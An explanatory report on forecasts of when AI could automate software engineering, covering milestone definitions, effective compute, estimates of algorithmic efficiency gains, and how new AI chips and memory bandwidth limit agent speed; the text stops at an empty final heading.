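# How soon AI could take over software work, and how far more efficient computing and new chips will carry it

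## What the forecasts predict and the terms they use

Software engineering covers deciding what a program should do, writing, testing and reviewing it, and then running and maintaining it. AI systems now do a large and growing part of this work, and several forecasters and company leaders expect them to do most or all of it soon, though they disagree widely about how soon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in January 2026 that AI could handle "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, according to HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026). Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for a related milestone. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in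 ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, puts the near-complete automation of AI research at about 2032. The sharpest disputes are over short-range forecasts, which look from a few months to about three years ahead.

Some of this spread arises because people define the milestones differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Some of it comes from single assumptions that greatly affect the result. One parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model sets whether each doubling in the length of task AI can finish comes more easily than the last, and METR notes that changing this parameter alone could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters also attach different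 conditions to their dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

### Four milestones

People who say that AI will "automate software engineering" may mean any of these:

1. AI writes most lines of code.
2. AI can do most software tasks from end to end.
3. A leading AI company would sooner give up its software engineers than its AI. Forecasters call an AI this good an Automated Coder.
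4. Software jobs disappear.

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest of these to reach and to misread. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months later at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that this had come true even inside Anthropic, though Amodei maintains that it did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share at more than 80% in May 2026, counting only code that staff merged into the company's codebase. That count may leave out a good deal of throwaway code.

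Whatever the right count, the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that computers run. Amodei agreed, and called lines of code "a very weak criterion". At his company, Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. Forecasters use "uplift" to mean how many times more people produce with AI than they would without it. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, their median estimate was about four times, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

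End-to-end coding, as Amodei uses the term, includes setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos as well as writing code. He expects AI to manage all of this in one or two years. He and his critics define an engineer's job differently, so they could agree on everything AI can do and still disagree on whether it can do most software work. Patel suggested that the job also includes setting out a vision of what to build, but Amodei replied that this belongs to the company, not the engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses only the middle.

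The Automated Coder milestone avoids some of that trouble because it is defined by a choice. An AI meets it if a leading AI company, forced to choose, would lay off its engineers rather than stop using the AI for coding. The engineers could still be useful, since the company only has to value them less than the AI. The definition doesn't cover ordinary businesses, which may have less computing power, older models and messier software than a leading AI company. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also requires the AI to choose research directions and interpret experiments better than people do.

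Job losses are the last step in these forecasts, and they may not follow from the earlier ones. Amodei told Patel that AI could do every task in today's job and engineers might still find work at a higher level, managing what the AI does. He expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually, but he treats this as a separate, later step. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI alone will cause such a fall. Leading figures in the industry also disagree. In interviews that Platformer ran in 2026, Google's James Manyika said that technology has got better at automating tasks but not jobs, while Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, believes the end of software engineering as people know it has already begun.

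### Computing and efficiency

Most forecasts start from computing power, or "compute", which researchers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to produce a model, and inference compute is the number the finished model uses to run. A company pays for training once per model and for inference every time someone gives the model a task, so training compute mainly affects what AI can do and inference compute mainly affects what the work costs. Inference compute also affects what AI can do, because many current models do better when they use more of it on a problem. For scale, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

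The training compute a developer can afford depends on its budget and the price per operation, which better chips lower. A forecasting model from Epoch AI combines spending and hardware price-performance to calculate the physical compute available in a given year.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If last year's methods took 10^25 operations to reach a certain test score and this year's take 10^24, efficiency has risen tenfold. Forecasters call this growth algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that the name is probably wrong, because much of the gain seems to come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

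Some researchers give growth as a multiple per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every d months, a year contains 12/d doublings, so

growth per year = 2^(12/d)

In 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, summarised research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every 9 months, which is a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, each year. Because growth compounds, the 8-month rate gives a 23-fold increase over three years and the 9-month rate a 16-fold one. A yearly growth factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12/log2(g) months.

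### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine physical compute and efficiency into a single quantity:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

Effective compute assumes that a developer with twice the chips and a developer with methods twice as efficient should end up with equally able models. If, for illustration, physical compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 a year and doubles about every 4 months. Doubling would take about 7.6 months if only efficiency kept improving, and about 9 months if only physical compute kept growing.

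Real forecasts use other inputs, and the results are very sensitive to them. METR assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year in the near term and efficiency by a factor of 5 a year as of January 2026. Together, these make effective compute grow 13-fold a year, doubling in a little over 3 months. The growth rate of efficiency is much less certain than that of compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If physical compute grows at the illustrative 2.5 times a year, the doubling time of effective compute falls from about 5 months at the low end of that range to less than 2 at the high end.

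There are also reasons to distrust the product. It gives an improvement in method the same multiple at every scale, but some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In that case, part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from larger runs and would end if the runs stopped growing. The definition also refers to "a given level of ability", so calculating effective compute requires first choosing a way to measure ability. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts depend on the concept, concedes that it needs such a measure and that treating training compute as one number that determines ability is "increasingly fraught".

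### Measuring ability

The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for software, a model receives a real open-source codebase and bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. When scores are that high, the benchmark is no longer useful for determining which of two good models is better.

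Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. An early chatbot produced a snippet for an engineer to copy and paste, but an agent edits the files, runs the program, reads the error and tries again. Researchers measure an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, based on how long the task takes a human.

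To follow progress over periods longer than any one benchmark lasts, Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Models that have taken several of the same tests let the researchers work out which tests are harder, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on the harder ones. The formula that Epoch AI fits is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

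where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Add 1/α points of capability and the expected score rises to 73%. Further gains in capability then add less and less to the score as it approaches 100%.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale was set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) 150, so a model that scores 165 is not necessarily 10% more capable than one that scores 150. The index also measures general ability, so the ranking for software can differ. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1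 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version restricted to software engineering.

In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, and it takes the current pace as 15 points a year. If effective compute grew at the illustrative rate of 7.5 times a year, each tenfold increase would add about 17 points.

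### The chain behind the forecasts

In these forecasts, more chips and better methods raise effective compute, which makes AI more capable, so agents can finish longer tasks. If agents can also do those tasks cheaply enough, employers may replace people with AI. Any one of these steps could fail even if the others hold.

The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth slows in the near future as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy. Slower growth in compute would probably slow efficiency gains too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models task length as a function of efficiency multiplied by training compute, and assumes that efficiency gains come from experiments that also need compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. The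 assumption is contestable because it leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could find better methods without much more compute. AI that speeds up AI research is the main reason to think task length might start to grow faster than the current trend.

Further increases in effective compute might also improve ability less than they used to. Whitfill and colleagues checked their relation within two families of models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. It held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some levelling off at the top, but they do not regard this as decisive. Anthropic acknowledges that scaling might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, but it thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it measures is still improving at the usual pace. Anthropic sells these models, which is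 a reason to discount its confidence a little. Ability on tests may also not carry over to the job, particularly when the results are hard to check. Amodei told Patel that this kind of task was his one bit of fundamental uncertainty, even on long timescales.

The last links are economic. An agent may be able to finish a week-long task but use inference compute that costs more than a week of an engineer's time. Even a cheap, capable agent takes time to spread through a large company, which has to get legal approval, change security permissions and rewrite old software to work with it. The company then has to decide how to use the agent. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, according to Amodei, companies can either do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources they have.

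## How much less computation each level of ability needs every year

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers pick a level of performance and find how much training compute it took to reach it in different years. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading neural network of 2012. By 2019, the most efficient design matched that accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, which means the compute needed halved about every 15 months. Some other fields moved faster. A new translation system outperformed one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. These comparisons are fairly easy to trust because somebody trained both systems, but each one covers a single task.

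Most research on language models covers pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers score a model by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length.

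### The 8-month estimate

The standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection of text called Penn Treebank. They then fitted variants of this equation:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y0))

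L is the loss, and E is the part that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited data. These terms form a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues added the two exponential factors. Y is the year a model came out, Y0 is a base year, and a and b set how fast better methods shrink each kind of extra loss.

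A newer model therefore gets the same loss as an older one with fewer parameters and less data. In this equation, the "effective" size of a model with fixed N doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and its effective data doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add up. If T_N and T_D are the two doubling times, the doubling time for compute, T_C, follows from

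1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The estimate from the real data was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency would grow 6.3-fold a year at the short end of that interval and 1.8-fold a year at the long end. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

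If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. No pair of models in the data shows a gain close to that large, and Ho and colleagues warned against relying on the extrapolation. Developers were improving their methods and enlarging their training runs at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The equation also can't distinguish better training text from better use of the same text, and it assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

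### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

That last assumption now looks wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs to see where the 22,000-fold gain came from. The oldest was an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The newest was a modern version of the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and can use all the earlier tokens directly. Nearly all language models are now Transformers.

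Small training runs accounted for only a fraction of the gain. When researchers removed modern components from a Transformer one at a time, they found that most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings together predicts that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 because the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token, brings the total to about 76 times.

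The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the efficiency gap between them widens with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The curves imply a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, about 10^22 operations, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers alone accounts for a factor of 352.

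This happens because the two designs follow different power laws. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−p) for an LSTM trained with compute C, and as C^(−q) for a Transformer, with q larger than p. The Transformer's advantage is then proportional to C^(1 − p/q), so it grows with the compute budget even if nobody improves the Transformer.

Another change that matters more at large scale was in how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. A 2020 formula by Kaplan and colleagues had led them to build models that were too big for the amount of text they trained on, until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Improvements that work equally well at all scales add a factor of only 2.6. The total gain comes to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a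 year, but it is uncertain, since an earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain, whereas Ho and colleagues had credited it with only about a fifth of the progress.

Gundlach and colleagues show that bigger budgets alone can make algorithms appear to improve steadily. They use a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that get bigger each year but otherwise stay the same. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2.

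The paper assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a 63% yearly gain means that the advantage over the LSTM rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. By this rough calculation, the advantage would grow by about 27% a year if compute only doubled each year, and it would stop growing if compute did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the current growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year. A slowdown would also make new methods harder to find, because an idea that helps only in large runs may look unimpressive in a small test.

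The exact numbers are less certain than the general result. In its February 2026 guide to the subject, Epoch AI notes that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 operations, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. The trend in the gap might change beyond the tested range. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain if the difference between the power laws is 25% larger or smaller. But the study stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

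### Catching up is cheaper than leading

Estimates for the years since 2023 are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and measures ability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had needed. The median slope is a 16-fold saving in compute a year. An average weighted by the author's judgment of how much each level should count gives about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halves about every two months.

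These figures measure how cheaply a developer can match an ability that some other model already has. Getting a new ability for the first time is a different problem, and the two rates can be far apart. Suppose a leading company uses 10^25 operations to train the first model that scores 50 on some index. A year later:

- Better training methods have made everyone's compute 3 times as productive. If the leading company spends another 10^25 operations, it gets what 3 × 10^25 would have bought before, and perhaps a score of 55.
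- A smaller company only wants to score 50. It uses the same better methods, and it can also train on answers written by the leader's model and copy choices the leader had to discover by trial and error. Say these shortcuts save another factor of 7. It now needs about 5 × 10^23 operations, 21 times less than the leader did.

Progress at the frontier was 3-fold and catch-up progress was 21-fold, and both figures are correct. The leader can't use the smaller company's shortcuts to reach 55, because no model that scores 55 exists yet. The frontier rate is therefore the one needed to estimate when AI will first be able to do a given kind of software work, while the catch-up rate is more relevant to how soon afterwards many companies will be able to offer it.

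The studies also measure different things. The 8-month figure covers only pretraining, whereas the index MIRI used also reflects gains from post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using 10 times more pretraining compute. Spread over two years, the switch would add a factor of about 3 a year, but it also made the models more expensive to run.

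In the comments on MIRI's post, one critic argued that the result was an overestimate because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, to have seen the test questions and to have had reasoning training. The post's author accepted the problems with the benchmarks but considered reasoning training real algorithmic progress, like the Transformer. The author also acknowledged that it might be unfair to compare models that use very different amounts of inference compute. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that catch-up progress is well above 3-fold a year. The post's author forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

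Individual cases also support a high rate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model with a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. In September 2026 the start-up Magic matched a later DeepSeek base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million, as it reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic's comparison is with open models, so some of the saving could come from methods that leading companies already use privately.

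### Data, distillation and one-time gains

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and doubts that algorithms have been improving exponentially at all. Three claims seem to confirm each other: the 8-month halving, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold improvement a year, and an estimate that the efficiency of running models improves about 3-fold a year. Byrnes thinks they agree by coincidence and each has a different explanation.

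On the 8-month figure, Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues, who argue that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction became more valuable as models grew, and that the statistical estimates counted this as new progress every year. He finds Amodei's figure of 4-fold a year implausible because it would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, and he suspects that it counts some gains twice. His own guess is that the core learning algorithm has improved by perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, on top of the Transformer itself. Several commenters objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may have risen as companies hired more researchers. Byrnes softened his wording but still reads the claim as implying at least a 3,000-fold gain.

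Byrnes attributes the falling cost of running models mostly to distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. A commenter replied that this should be a one-time gain, because once every company distils its models, small models should improve only as fast as large ones do. Byrnes answered that a model of fixed size, say 50 billion parameters, will be better if it is distilled from this year's best model than from last year's, so the smallest model that can reach a given score keeps shrinking. The commenter largely accepted this. So distillation can keep lowering the cost of existing abilities as long as somebody keeps building better large models, which distillation can't produce.

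(Prices are a poor guide to training efficiency for other reasons too. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a simple conversion of Epoch AI's median price decline would imply that training becomes 1,600 times as efficient each year, which is far too high.)

Byrnes also attributes much of the gain to data. Developers now filter web pages, rewrite text with other models and pay experts to write examples. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author compared the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years, in fairly small pretraining runs. They concluded that most of the gain came from the data, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. The size of the effect is in dispute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study whose new collection reportedly made training 10 times as efficient,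 but most of the older web collections in that study were within a factor of 3 of each other.

Some of the replies to Byrnes have merit. One critic listed newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including Muon, a procedure for updating a model's parameters that may halve the compute needed by itself. Gundlach answered that these came after the period the paper covers, which is fair, but it means the paper can't show that progress has slowed since 2023. Another commenter defended the original statistics, arguing that the data after 2018 include models of different sizes from different years, so the equation should show no progress if later models were no better for the same compute. In practice, size and date rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

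Efficiency has probably improved quickly, but only partly because of better algorithms, independent of data and scale. Epoch AI has doubts about the name "algorithmic progress" but still thinks nearly all the evidence points to fast improvement. It warns, though, that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of 10.

### Training-speed contests

Public contests avoid some of these problems by fixing the target in advance. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, entrants try to train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a set loss on a set body of text as fast as possible. Neither better data nor larger budgets can therefore explain the gains.

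New records have arrived very unevenly. They reflect engineering as well as new methods, because the contest measures time, not operations. Byrnes notes that in 2024 contestants gained 9% just by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library they used. He thinks such savings are large when the starting point is crude but then reach a limit, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. The contest also misses any method that helps only at large scale, since its model has only 124 million parameters. The contest is good evidence that people keep finding savings on a fixed problem, but a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate at the frontier.

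Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches the full-size GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The cost fell 600-fold, halving every nine months, which is close to the figure from Ho and colleagues. But part of this drop in dollars comes from cheaper chips. Nanochat also learns from carefully selected educational text, while GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

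### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on its pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The figures are its models' log-perplexity, another name for loss, on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve important open problems in mathematics about 0.76. GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next token was on average equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the newer model.

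Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply during 2026. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. An estimate based only on pretraining loss would therefore have missed most of what made those models better. A flat score could also hide efficiency gains if OpenAI used them to make its models cheaper rather than more accurate.

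The measurements are also open to some doubt, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores, and because the test set is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Microsoft has since scored its MAI-2 base model on the same test, with the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

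These figures don't give a rate of algorithmic progress, because OpenAI didn't say how much compute each model took. It attributes the sharp fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, but doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. If it is 0.50, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 13% of the removable loss, which would take about 5 times more effective compute under the power law that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers. If it is 0.65, the same fall removes 27% and would take about 28 times more. Different data would follow a different power law, but the result would still depend heavily on the lowest possible loss.

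### How long the gains can last

Several sources of past efficiency gains can run out. Developers can switch to the Transformer or correct the balance between model size and data only once. Chips have a maximum speed, and engineers can't store a number in less than one bit. Distillation requires a better model to copy. Gains that grow with scale require growing budgets. This is probably the most important limit, because it would apply to both existing and new methods.

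However, researchers may find another change as large as the Transformer, and AI may help them find it. OpenAI notes that simple ideas in this field have often gone unnoticed for years, and thinks a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to its use of AI. It found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the review.

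Past rates alone are a weak guide for forecasting. Ho and colleagues' interval for the doubling time implies that efficiency will grow between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold in one year, and between 6-fold and 256-fold in three.

Forecasters can disagree about how fast efficiency is growing and still make the same forecast of ability, as long as training compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Suppose two forecasters agree that frontier models have been gaining 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index while training compute grew 5-fold a year, but one believes that efficiency grew 3-fold a year and the other 10-fold. If these trends continue, both will predict a 15-point gain next year, because the forecaster who assumes faster growth in effective compute must also assume that a given increase in it adds less ability.

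The two forecasters disagree only if the growth in compute changes. If training budgets stopped growing and efficiency gains continued, the first would expect about 6 points a year and the second about 9. Someone who thinks all the efficiency gains came from larger training runs would expect no improvement. Extrapolating the recent trend is therefore fairly safe for a one-year forecast, even though nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. A three-year forecast depends much more on whether developers can keep getting enough chips.

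## New chips and the growth of computing capacity

Developers get more computing power by buying more chips and by buying better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. Their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, and their power needs doubled every year.

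### What changes between generations

A new generation of chips improves some capabilities much more than others, and arithmetic speed usually rises the most. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* compares Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, with its new Rubin chip. Low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, rose 11-fold.

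New chips can do more arithmetic partly because they use shorter numbers. If a developer stores each weight (parameter) in 4 bits instead of 8, a chip can hold twice as many weights, read twice as many per second, and usually do about twice as many operations in the same time. Shorter numbers are less precise, so developers have to learn how to use them without making the model worse. Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to become widely used.

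Memory size and memory bandwidth don't always improve together. Nvidia sells its GB200 and GB300 chips in racks of 72. According to specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a GB300 rack can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than a GB200 rack and has about 54% more memory, but its memory bandwidth is the same, at 576 terabytes per second (TB/s), or 8 TB/s per chip.

The links between chips matter because the best models don't fit on a single chip. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and a GB300 chip holds less than 300 gigabytes. Several chips therefore have to share the model and exchange results for every token they produce.

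Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than speed. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan cites a figure from the supercomputer study of 34% more computing per watt each year. At that rate, a company that wants 2.5 times as much computing in a year needs nearly 1.9 times as much power.

### Why memory limits an agent's speed

A model can read a whole prompt at once, but it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read every weight that the model uses for that token, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. According to Wing VC, a chip serving only a few users does one or two operations for every byte it reads, when it could do 200 to 300. This puts an upper bound on the speed of a single stream of text:

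tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights read per token

In a mixture-of-experts model, the active weights are only a small part of the whole.

Suppose a model has 32 billion active weights, stored in 4 bits (half a byte) each. A chip must then read 16 GB from memory for each token. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, give memory bandwidths of 6 TB/s for AMD's MI325X and 8 TB/s for its successor, the MI355X. The older chip can therefore produce at most 6,000 / 16 = 375 tokens per second, and the newer one 8,000 / 16 = 500. The limit rises by a third, however much faster the newer chip does arithmetic.

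Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 have the same limit of 500 tokens per second because both read memory at 8 TB/s. Rubin reads 11 times as fast as the A100, which managed about 2 TB/s. That gives Rubin a speed of about 22 TB/s and a limit of 1,375 tokens per second. If an agent has to write 100,000 tokens one after another, the minimum time falls from 200 seconds on the GB200 or GB300 to 73 on Rubin.

Agents are harder to run quickly because they accumulate long histories. A model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a "KV cache", and the chip has to read both this cache and the weights to generate each new token. For Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, Epoch AI calculates that the cache takes up about 0.28 GB at 8,500 tokens. In Nvidia's data on one set of agent tasks, the median history grows from 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. At 200,000 tokens,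 the cache would take up about 6.5 GB, and the limit for the model above on an 8 TB/s chip would fall from 500 tokens per second to about 355.

When several chips share a model, their bandwidths add up, so the limit for a whole rack is far higher, but the chips lose time exchanging results. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real test runs and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. That delay alone limits a model to 200 steps per second. Operators can get several tokens from one step by having a small model draft them and the large model check them together. Epoch AI estimates that this makes the writing stage about three times as fast.

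### Serving many users at once

A single user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic idle, so operators run many requests together in a batch. The chips read the weights once per step and use them for everybody. Epoch AI worked this out for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Reading the trillion weights 1,000 times takes about 869 milliseconds, regardless of the number of users. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can read and calculate at the same time, so with B users the total is whichever takes longer:

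time in milliseconds = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B)

Going from 100 users to 869 increases the rack's total output about sixfold and slows each user down by only 30%. Beyond 869 users, the rack has no spare arithmetic capacity, so doubling the number of users halves each user's speed and leaves total output unchanged.

Long histories make batching much less useful. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack runs out of spare arithmetic capacity at 130 users. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The caches also fill the chips' memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs its own tests of chips on agent work, notes that operators have to move some of this data to slower memory or disks.

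### Chips on sale and on the way

Nvidia provides more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon provide much of the rest with chips they design themselves. Epoch AI works out Nvidia's sales of each chip from the company's revenue and its comments to investors, so the early dates below are estimates.

| Maker | Chip | First sales or announced date |
|---|---|---|
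| Nvidia | H100 and later H200 (Hopper) | Third quarter of 2022 |
| Nvidia | GB200 (Blackwell) | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Nvidia | GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Nvidia | Vera Rubin (VR200) | Shipping by October 2026 |
| Nvidia | Rubin Ultra | Announced for the second half of 2027 |
| Nvidia | Feynman | Announced for 2028 |
| Google | TPU v6e | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Google | TPU v7 | November 2025 |
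| Amazon | Trainium2 | 2024 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | December 2025 |
| Amazon | Trainium4 | Previewed in December 2025 without a date |

The dates for Rubin Ultra and Feynman come from the roadmap Nvidia presented in March 2025. Nvidia (2026) described Rubin in January as a platform of six chips, including the main processor and the networking parts. In March it added a seventh, Groq 3 LPX, which is meant for running models with very little delay.

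### Makers' claims and other measurements

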